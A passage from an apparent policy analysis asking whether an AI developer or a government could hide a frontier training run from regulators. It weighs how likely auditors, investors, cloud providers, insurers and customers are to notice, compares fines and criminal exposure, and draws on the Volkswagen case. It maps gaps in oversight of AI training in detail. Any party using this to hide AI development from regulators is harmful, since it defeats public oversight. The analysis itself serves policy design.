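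A listed company in the United States has to publish results every quarter and audited accounts every year. Its chief executive and finance chief must certify them, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Listing also attracts analysts and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), who have a financial reason to look for problems. OpenAI is privately held, so its investors can sue if it deceives them, but far fewer people see its figures than see a listed company's.

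Even so, listed companies don't have to itemise their training runs. Anthropic's prospectus reports $9.7 billion in research and development computing for the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. That would pay for about 20 runs the size of Grok 4's. If final training runs took up to a quarter of that spending, as they did at the three developers with public figures, Anthropic could have spent up to $2.4 billion on them. An analyst matching the six-month total against the models Anthropic has released could easily miss a half-billion-dollar run. A $3 billion run would be harder to miss because it would make up almost a third of the total.

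A secret training run would be harder for outsiders to spot at Google DeepMind or xAI because they are part of much larger businesses. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so even a $3 billion run would cost less than 1% of that.

Some checks that come with listing also start late. A newly listed American company doesn't have to report on its internal financial controls until its second annual report. For Anthropic, that probably means early 2028, so a one-year covert run started today would be over by then.

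### Investors and lenders

Investors ask the most questions just before they invest. In a private funding round, they normally require the company to promise in writing that it complies with the law. In a public offering, the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) have a stronger reason to check, because they are liable for a misleading prospectus unless they investigated reasonably. When Anthropic (2026) announced its filing, it named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as sources for copies of its prospectus.

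An underwriter can read contracts and interview managers, but it can't reconstruct what a company's chips computed. It would mostly rely on the firm's lawyers and executives to tell it whether the firm complied with AI law, and they are the people most likely to have decided not to declare the run. The investigation also covers only the period up to the sale, so the banks' checks for Anthropic's listing in November would not cover a run that started in December 2026.

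After the sale, the board is the main check. Many AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important legal risks. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. If they discovered a covert training run, they would have to deal with it, but they wouldn't necessarily have to tell a regulator.

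Boards can also know little about what their companies are doing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, even though nobody was trying to keep the launch from regulators.

Investors' leverage also depends on how much the firm needs them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, and that a special class of shares lets its founders largely run the company indefinitely. A secret training run costing $0.5 billion to $3 billion would use 0.4% to 2.3% of that cash. The firm wouldn't need to borrow, and a suspicious investor couldn't easily force an answer.

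Use-of-proceeds terms, which limit how a company may spend the money it raises, do little to expose a covert training run. They are usually broad enough to include "research" or "computing", so the run would comply with them. Lenders can set tighter conditions, especially when a loan pays for a particular data centre, but they mainly want to know whether the building exists and whether the borrower can repay them. An undeclared training run changes neither unless someone finds out.

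### What an auditor checks

Auditors give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large or important enough to affect an investor's decisions. To judge whether an error is material, they often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit before tax or up to 1% of revenue. Adding the third-quarter figure in Mowshowitz to the half-year total in Kahn puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at about $33 billion. One percent of that is $330 million, so even a training run at the bottom of the cost range would exceed the threshold.

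But the size of the run matters only if the accounts misstate it. If the firm records the $0.5 billion as research and development computing, the accounts are correct, because that is what the money was spent on.

The auditor would probably still examine the computing contract, because auditors concentrate on the largest contracts. They would read the agreement, compare invoices with payments and perhaps ask the supplier to confirm how much the firm owed. This would show how much computing the firm had bought and at what price. An hour on an H100 costs the same whether the chip is training a declared model, training a secret one or answering customers' questions, so the auditor could confirm every payment without learning anything about the model.

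An auditor probably comes closest to noticing a secret training run when checking how a firm splits its costs between serving customers and research. Anthropic reports these costs separately, at $2.4 billion and $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and moving costs from one to the other would change its gross profit. To test the split, an auditor may need internal records of which teams used which chips, and those records could show a large research project under a code name. But the auditor would have no accounting reason to ask how many computing operations the project took or whether the firm had told the European Commission about it.

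If the auditor of a listed company finds a sign of law-breaking, US securities law requires the auditor to assess whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, to make sure the audit committee knows, even if the amount is small. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it, the matter can reach the SEC. Under SEC guidance from 1999, even a small misstatement can be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction.

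Still, auditors don't normally search for breaches of laws that have only an indirect effect on the accounts. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny compared with $330 million. A European fine could be large enough to matter, but only if the firm had to notify the Commission. The US audit regulator proposed in 2023 that auditors look harder for law-breaking of all kinds, but postponed the plan in late 2024 after strong opposition.

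An engineer with access to training records would have a much better chance of detecting a secret training run than an accountant would. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside the company. Their ability to find an undeclared run would depend on whether they could see all of the firm's computing or only the models it chose to show them.

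### Cloud and chip suppliers

A cloud provider knows more than an investor or an auditor because it runs the machines. It records how many chips a customer used and for how long, partly for billing, and can often measure power and network traffic too. A large training run typically keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, while the load from serving a model to users rises and falls over the day. The provider could use the hardware method described earlier to estimate roughly how many operations a customer had carried out.

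Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that this makes cloud providers natural record keepers for AI regulation. They could check a developer's reports against their own data without reading its code. No American law requires them to do this for domestic customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report their large training runs, but the proposal appears never to have become a rule, and it wouldn't have covered American firms.

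Without such a duty, a provider wouldn't know whether a run was covert. It could see that Anthropic had done a large training run, but every frontier developer does those, and the provider couldn't check what Anthropic had told the authorities. Contracts also normally require it to keep a customer's business confidential.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its computing needs and use it to compete. As competitors, they would have a reason to report an unlawful run, but they would be reporting one of their largest customers and damaging their own investments. According to Kahn, Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, so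 these companies seem more likely to stay silent unless the law required them to report.

Each provider also sees only its own share of a firm's computing. Forlini reports that Anthropic built software to distribute work across several clouds and types of chip, to save money and avoid depending on one supplier. Calculating the firm's total would require records from every provider. A single frontier run is easier to spot than the total, because its chips usually need fast connections to one another, so most of the work would probably take place with one provider.

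This check may weaken as AI companies take more control of their computing. Through a new programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases data centres that outside partners build and manage. It will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A landlord can see how much electricity a building uses but may not have the detailed usage records that a cloud provider has. Google and xAI already run much of their training on chips owned by their own corporate groups, so they may have no outside cloud provider that could notice secret training.

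Chip makers know less about what their chips are used for. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to a customer and may learn about faults when it repairs them. US export controls make sellers pay attention to where advanced chips go and who will use them, especially if the chips might end up in China. Once a chip has reached an approved American data centre, the seller has no general duty to ask what it is used to train.

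Public filings fill only some of the gaps. SpaceX's prospectus lists its contract with Anthropic by name, but capefearadvisors notes that the two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear only within those companies' totals. A single training run would also barely show in Anthropic's own totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the obligations due within 12 months at $70.7 billion, and a run costing $0.5 billion to $3 billion would be about 0.7 to 4% of that.

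### Insurers

An insurer questions a company before agreeing to cover it, and usually again each year. If the company gives a false answer on something important, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy or refuse to pay. Directors' liability insurance matters most here because it pays for executives' legal defence when investors sue them. An executive who hid a training run might therefore face a lawsuit without that protection.

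That gives the firm a reason to answer honestly, but only if the insurer asks about undeclared training. Insurers are still deciding how much AI risk to accept. Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies has little reason to pay for an inspection of a developer's training records.

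This could change if insurers started selling large policies for harm caused by frontier models. They would want to know about every model that could lead to a claim, including unreleased ones, much as a property insurer may want to inspect a factory before covering it.

### Customers and the capacity they have paid for

Business customers often require AI suppliers to promise that they comply with the law. A covert training run could break that promise, but a customer would have to learn of the run before acting on the breach. Most customers rely on an independent report about the supplier's security controls rather than inspecting the supplier themselves, and such a report wouldn't be expected to cover undeclared research.

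Banks and insurers in the EU have stronger rights. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts for technology that supports critical functions to give both the customer and the regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank that relied on Anthropic's Claude models for such a function could use these rights to examine how the company provides the service. The rights probably wouldn't cover a separate model that the bank had never bought.

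Customers would notice a shortage of computing capacity. A training run the size of Grok 4's, spread over three months, would take a tenth of the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If the firm took some of that capacity from serving customers, those customers would get slower answers or hit lower usage limits. Customers who had paid for reserved capacity would complain first because they have a contractual right to it. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, according to Kahn.

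Customers couldn't tell whether poor service was caused by a covert training run or by something else, such as a rush of new users or a fault in a data centre. Even a fall in sales would be ambiguous. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to causes including unpopular models, problems with data retention and a strong competitor.

The shortage could still be expensive for the firm. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue on $2.4 billion of computing for customers, or about $6.80 for each dollar. Let $s$ be the share of the covert run's computing that comes from paying customers and that a declared run would have left alone. The lost revenue then adds about

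$$\Delta m = 6.8\,s$$

to the concealment premium. If a tenth of the run displaces customers in this way, $m$ rises by about 0.7, which is as much as paying off 1,000 insiders would add on a $3 billion run.

The formula probably overstates the loss, because a firm would cut its least profitable users first and some customers would wait. A declared run also needs chips, so $s$ is above zero only if secrecy stops the firm from renting extra capacity or choosing a quieter time. About 80% of Anthropic's computing went to research, so it could borrow from its own experiments without losing sales immediately, although this would slow the development of later models.

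About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Customers who leave may not come back, so a few weeks of poor service could cost Anthropic more than a few weeks of sales.

### Software vendors

Most companies keep sales records, personnel files and internal messages in software that other companies supply. These vendors can make a covert training run easier to discover even if they know nothing about it.

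In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages among the information they reached.

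Anthropic said the agents didn't reach its source code, its customers' conversations or its model weights (the parameters of a trained model). It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed the access the same day. This suggests that the company protects its models better than its office systems, which is sensible if the main fear is theft. But someone looking for evidence of a secret training run wouldn't need the weights, and would find a few messages about whether to notify a regulator more useful.

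The intrusion shows that an outsider can learn about a firm's internal business without an employee's help, which the leak-rate model in the previous section leaves out. But one intrusion isn't enough to estimate a yearly probability of discovery, and Anthropic has probably fixed the weaknesses that Cathedral used. An intruder also might not go to the authorities. A criminal might blackmail the firm instead, and a foreign intelligence service might stay quiet and keep reading.

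### How often outsiders catch fraud

Corporate fraud is the best-studied case of companies hiding things from investors and auditors. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only a third of it comes to light. The estimate relies on a natural experiment. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with investors and journalists, examined them much more closely than usual.

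Let $q$ be the share of companies committing fraud and $d$ the share of frauds that normally come to light. The rate of detected fraud should be $dq$ among companies that had used other auditors. Among Andersen's former clients, it should be $q$ if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud. Dividing the first rate by the second gives $d$, which was about one third. The study then estimated that around 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 14%.

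The extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds, so the true detection rate is probably below a third. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse. If they were more dishonest, the estimate of $d$ is too low, but the economists tested for this and found little sign of it.

Their earlier study of who reveals fraud makes the record of investors and auditors look even worse. Of the frauds that came to light, auditors revealed 10%, shareholders only 3% and lenders none. If only a third of frauds come to light, auditors reveal about 3% of all frauds and shareholders about 1%. Employees reveal about 6%, less than half the 14% used for AI staff in the central example. The 14% may therefore be too high, though AI researchers seem unusually willing to talk.

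The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows that an auditor can miss a very large problem for years. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist. The audit firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY hadn't asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and had relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

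The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, five years before the company collapsed. In 2019 the German financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The fraud was exposed only after a second audit firm, KPMG, carried out a special investigation and couldn't confirm that the money was there. Five years would be more than enough to complete a covert training run and use the model.

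Better standard auditing would have exposed Wirecard years earlier, because money it reported was missing. The same auditing might do almost nothing to detect covert training, because the firm really has bought the computing and its supplier would truthfully confirm the bill.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely outsiders are to expose a covert run. If employees reveal 17% of detected frauds, everyone else reveals 83%, or about 28% of all frauds. That looks like a generous upper limit for covert training, since a covert run needn't leave any false figure for an outsider to find. The lower limit might be 1%, for a firm that owns its data centres and has plenty of spare capacity. A central guess of 5% seems reasonable for a firm that rents most of its chips. Combining that 5% with the 14% for staff, and treating the two as independent, gives a detection probability of about 18%.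 Legally requiring cloud providers to report large runs would probably raise this probability more than any change to auditing, since a regulator could compare their reports with the developer's declarations.

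## What a firm and its executives lose if caught

If a firm has an 18% chance of being caught, every $1 billion it would lose through exposure lowers the expected payoff from a covert run by $180 million. Very little of the loss would come from American AI laws, whose maximum penalties are tiny compared with the cost of a run. The larger losses depend on the European Commission, investors and customers. Executives would risk prison mainly if they had lied to the federal government or investors.

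### Fines under AI laws

If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. The table compares the maximum penalties with that revenue and with the cost of a frontier training run.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of a $0.5 billion run | Share of a $3 billion run | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
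| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.2–0.6% | 0.03–0.1% | 0.002–0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 300% | 50% | 3% |

California can fine a firm $1 million for each violation, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about ten minutes. Suppose a firm left a model out of four quarterly risk summaries, broke its own safety framework and made a misleading statement about it. That might count as six violations, and the $6 million fine would be 1.2% of the cost of the cheapest frontier run.

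Both states originally planned penalties ten times as high. California cut the penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the state legislature. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original amounts would have been small compared with the cost of a training run.

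New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state, and charges $1,000 a day if they don't. But the statement required by the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the company, its owners and its contacts, not its training runs, so a firm could file it truthfully and still hide a run.

These state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not owe them.

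A bigger weakness is that neither state law lets officials take the model away. The break-even formula assumes that a firm caught in time gets none of the model's value, but a firm caught only under SB 53 could probably file the missing documents, pay the penalty and keep the model. Its expected penalty for one violation would be 18% of $1 million, or $180,000. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models, including the photo app company Everalbum in 2021, but that case concerned misuse of customers' photos.

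The European fine is large enough to matter. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets it fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, and requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the breach. The maximum is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue the preceding year. For Google, it could exceed $10 billion if the Commission counted all of Alphabet's revenue. A start-up without revenue would face at most €15 million, about 3% of the cost of the cheapest training run.

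The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so there is little evidence yet of how large its fines will be. The Next Web reports that the Commission can also restrict a provider's access to the European market. If Europe brought in a fifth of a leading lab's revenue (an assumption for illustration), losing that market for a year would cost $10 billion, far more than the fine.

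The EU AI Act may not cover a model that the firm never offered in Europe. But if the firm sells other models there and gives misleading answers to a formal information request, the European Commission can fine it for the answers alone.

### When hiding becomes a crime

None of these three laws provides for prison. To seek a prison sentence, US prosecutors would have to charge more general offences, each of which requires proof of more than an unreported training run.

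| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to the federal government | A knowing and wilful lie about something material in a federal matter, or concealment of it by a trick or scheme | 5 years |
| Securities fraud | A wilful material deception connected with buying or selling securities | 20 years, or 25 under a separate law on listed companies |
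| False certification | A chief executive or finance chief certified a periodic report knowing that it broke SEC reporting rules or misrepresented the company's finances | 10 years, or 20 if wilful |
| Export-control offence | A wilful export or transfer of a controlled item without the required licence | 20 years |

The false-statement law applies only to federal matters, and a charge of concealment generally requires a legal duty to disclose. No federal rule requires companies to report training runs, so not telling the federal government about one isn't an offence. The law also wouldn't normally cover a lie to California's emergency office, which receives the SB 53 summaries. An executive would risk prosecution for giving a false answer to the SEC, a congressional investigation or the federal specialists who test models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

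An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to creating a criminal penalty. A draft summarised by LegiPlex would have expanded the crime of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Securities fraud is the most likely charge against a listed company. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A company could be liable if it told investors it complied with AI law, or described a breach as something that might happen when it already had. The statement must also be material, and a defence lawyer would argue that a $1 million penalty hardly matters to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions. Low penalties in AI law therefore weaken the fraud case too, though the threat of losing the European market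 would strengthen it.

A false certification would be harder to prove. A firm could hide a training run without falsifying its accounts, so prosecutors would have to show that the certified report misled investors in some other way. Juries have also been reluctant to convict. The first chief executive tried under this law, Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

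Export-control law doesn't apply to an American firm that trains on lawfully bought chips in an American data centre. It could apply if the firm sent restricted chips abroad without a licence, or gave controlled technology to a foreign partner. The Biden administration also tried to control exports of the largest closed models' weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule.

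Where export law does apply, the penalties grow with the size of the offence. The civil maximum is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Rep. Keith Self, 2025). For an illegally exported cluster worth $3 billion to $5 billion, the maximum would be $6 billion to $10 billion. Self's bill would raise the multiple from two to four.

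The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, still concluded in 2026 that export penalties fail to deter. It blamed tight caps on civil penalties, but also said that wilfulness is hard to prove and that enforcement lacks resources. For very large shipments, the problems with proof and resources seem the more convincing explanation, since a cap of twice the value of the goods still allows a large fine. Prosecutors do bring some cases. The software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for exports to a Chinese military university, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted in March 2026 in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers.

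### Bills that would go further

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal proposal on frontier developers, was still pending in a House committee according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A firm that left a model out of its required risk summaries for a year could owe up to $365 million, or 73% of the cost of a $0.5 billion training run. Developing a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file would cost another $10,000 a day, though that statement only identifies the company.

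Under the bill, wilfully breaking an emergency order that the government issued to stop an imminent catastrophe would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk gives the maximum prison term as ten years. A covert training run would be a crime under this provision only if it defied such an order.

A Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to punishing an undeclared run directly. It would require developers, including those that have only started a training run above $10^{26}$ operations, to join a federal evaluation programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts the penalty for not joining at a minimum of $1 million a day, which a court couldn't reduce to a token amount.

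Only one of the bills would clearly send people to prison for the training itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules, and anyone who tried to get around the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which according to MeriTalk means forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. Reporting a training run wouldn't make it legal under this bill. The full text wasn't public when the sponsors announced the bill in September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so it is unclear how much training the pause would cover.

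Other proposals deal with different problems. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill that would impose criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a Senate draft that would create a duty of care and override state AI laws. The override could remove even the small penalties in SB 53 and RAISE.

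The most detailed model treaty, in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. A run of that size would cost about $1 million at Grok 4's prices. Smaller runs, down to a hundredth of that size, would require approval and monitoring. The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. That would make prosecution easier, since proving that a firm had undeclared chips is simpler than proving what the chips computed.

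Treaties normally apply to company executives through national criminal law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to pass criminal laws against what the treaty prohibits. An AI treaty could do the same, but executives would face no new prison term until countries passed such laws.

### Volkswagen

The closest precedent for a long technical deception by a company is Volkswagen's diesel fraud. From about 2006, engineers developed software that detected laboratory emissions tests. Cars ran their pollution controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road, where they could emit up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

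Nobody has established exactly how many Volkswagen employees knew about the emissions cheating. The head of the company's American business told Congress in 2015 that he believed a couple of software engineers were responsible. A year later, New York's attorney general alleged that dozens of employees had taken part, some of them senior. German prosecutors eventually charged several dozen people.

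If 100 people knew for nine years, Grimes's formula gives a 30% chance of exposure at a leak rate of $4\times10^{-4}$ and 58% at $10^{-3}$. So the long silence is consistent with the leak rates suggested for AI companies, even if the staff weren't unusually loyal.

Outsiders discovered the fraud almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean, and paid a small team at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to test three of them on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. The team published its results in May 2014.

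Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a supposed repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen explained the excess pollution. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told the California regulator about the software, against instructions from management, and the company formally admitted it two weeks later. The EPA made the case public on 18 September.

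Volkswagen's preference shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly to buy back cars and compensate owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three federal felonies and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Its total costs worldwide eventually passed €30 billion, or roughly 15% of its 2015 revenue.

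American courts sent two people to prison. The engineer James Liang received 40 months after cooperating with prosecutors, and Oliver Schmidt, who had managed Volkswagen's relations with American regulators, received seven years. Prosecutors charged about a dozen people in total, but most stayed in Germany, which generally doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States.

In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million. A court in Braunschweig convicted four more former managers and engineers in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years and the other for about two years and seven months. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive during most of the fraud, denies wrongdoing. His trial opened in 2024, but the court suspended it because of his health.

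Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but outsiders can't test a model used only inside an AI firm, so the firm would be harder to expose in this way. The American prosecution of Volkswagen also relied on false statements to federal regulators and buyers, and on the destruction of documents by about 40 employees. A carmaker has to apply to the EPA before it can sell a car, so it must either tell the truth or lie to a federal agency, whereas AI developers file no equivalent application.

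### Lost reputation

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin measured how much 585 companies lost, beyond their legal penalties, after the SEC pursued them between 1978 and 2002 for misrepresenting their finances. For each company, they added up the falls in its share price, relative to the market, on every date when news of the misconduct emerged.

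They then subtracted the cost of fines and lawsuits from the total. They also subtracted the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price, because shareholders lose that simply when the truth comes out. They attributed the rest to damage to the company's reputation, meaning that investors expected it to sell less or pay more for finance.

For every dollar by which a company falsely inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. It was calculated by subtracting the false inflation and the legal penalties from the total loss, so it includes any error in those two estimates.

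Multiplying the maximum fines by 7.5 would put the reputational loss from covert training anywhere from $7.5 million under SB 53 to $11 billion under the European law. But the ratio comes from cases where the company had deceived its own investors, who had good reason to charge it more for capital afterwards. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which suggests almost no reputational loss. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found in 2017 that British financial firms suffered reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine when their misconduct hurt customers or investors, but none when it hurt third parties.

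Covert training looks more like the environmental cases, because its direct victims are regulators and the public. Volkswagen sold a record number of cars in 2016, even though it had deceived its customers too. But AI companies sell to businesses that trust them with confidential data, and many of those customers can leave at short notice. A developer that advertises its caution would probably lose more than one that doesn't.

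The following estimates are for a listed company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Loss | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in California and New York | $1 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| European fine | None | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Settlements with investors and the SEC | None | $0.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Lost business | None | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
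| Total | About $1 million | $3.5 billion | $18.5 billion |

The central estimate assumes a fine of 1% of revenue and the loss of 5% of sales for a year. The high estimate assumes the maximum fine, the loss of 20% of sales, and settlements about as large as those that followed Enron's collapse. The low estimate is realistic for a firm that kept the model out of Europe and whose customers didn't care. Volkswagen paid 15% of its revenue, which would be $7.5 billion for the firm considered here, although much of Volkswagen's money went on repairing or buying back cars.

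If the chance of detection is 18%, the central loss estimate of $3.5 billion lowers the break-even premium by about 1.3 for a $0.5 billion training run and 0.2 for a $3 billion run.

### Would the threat of prison work better?

Shareholders pay a company's fine, and the executives who decided to hide the training run may own little of the company or have left by then. Insurance also protects executives. In 2021 Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, agreed to pay the company €11.2 million over the diesel emissions scandal, less than the roughly €16 million he had earned in 2014. Insurers agreed to pay up to €270 million. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or insurers, so in principle a modest chance of prison could deter them more than a fine of billions on the company.

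How much the threat of prison deters executives depends on how often courts impose it. In a companion study of 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for financial misrepresentation, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years. Multiplying 18% by 28% and 4.3 years gives an expected sentence of about 11 weeks. The expected sentence for covert training is probably shorter, because no law yet makes the training run itself a crime.

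Losing the job is a far more likely punishment. In the same study, 93% of those responsible had lost their jobs by the end of enforcement. A founder with special voting shares might be harder to remove.

Raising a fine beyond what a company is worth has no further effect, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a model would be worth $10 billion if it stayed secret, the training run costs $0.5 billion, and a lawful alternative is worth $1 billion. If the company has only $2 billion to lose, regulators would need a 71% chance of catching it in time to deter it. If it could lose $100 billion, an 8% chance would be enough.

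A leading lab does have that much to lose, but current laws don't allow penalties that large. If its only loss were the European maximum penalty of $1.5 billion, the probability of detection needed to deter it would be 74%, slightly higher than for the start-up that could lose everything. Higher statutory penalties would therefore still help deter large labs. They would add very little deterrence for a start-up that has spent its money on the training run, where only personal liability could provide the rest.

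Personal liability might also make detection more likely. Prosecutors can offer a junior employee leniency in return for evidence, as they did with Liang, so an engineer who could go to prison for a superior's decision has a reason to talk first. But the same threat can lead people to destroy evidence, as some Volkswagen employees did when they deleted documents once they expected an investigation.

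Requiring a signed declaration would be a fairly simple way to create that liability. The House Select Committee recommended that chief executives personally certify applications for high-risk export licences and face criminal liability for knowing or reckless falsehoods. If a federal law required the same certification for training runs, an executive who wanted to hide one would have to lie to the government in writing, and prosecutors would no longer need to show that investors had been misled.

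## What states can pay for and keep secret by law

A government that hid a training run from its treaty partners would avoid most of the financial losses and legal risks a firm would face. It has no shareholders to mislead, no paying customers to turn away and no domestic regulator that would fine it. It can also imprison people who reveal the secret. But it has to pay for background checks, guards and secure buildings. It also has fewer researchers to choose from, and some governments can't buy enough advanced chips at any price.

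### Budgets, land and power

The US government asked Congress for $81.9 billion for its National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. It asked for another $50.0 billion for military intelligence, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. Officials publish these two totals and almost nothing else. The details are in classified documents such as the annex to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

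A frontier training run at $0.5 billion to $3 billion would take 0.4 to 2.3% of the combined $131.9 billion intelligence budget. It would take at most 0.2% of the whole defence request, which the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) puts at about $1.5 trillion. A gigawatt data centre would be much harder to hide in the intelligence budget, because it would cost $38 billion, or 29% of the total.

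Governments also own suitable land. A military base already has fences and guards, and outsiders expect to be kept out. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs up to 180 megawatts, which one medium-sized gas plant can supply. Running its own plant saves a state little money, but it means no utility company has to know about the site.

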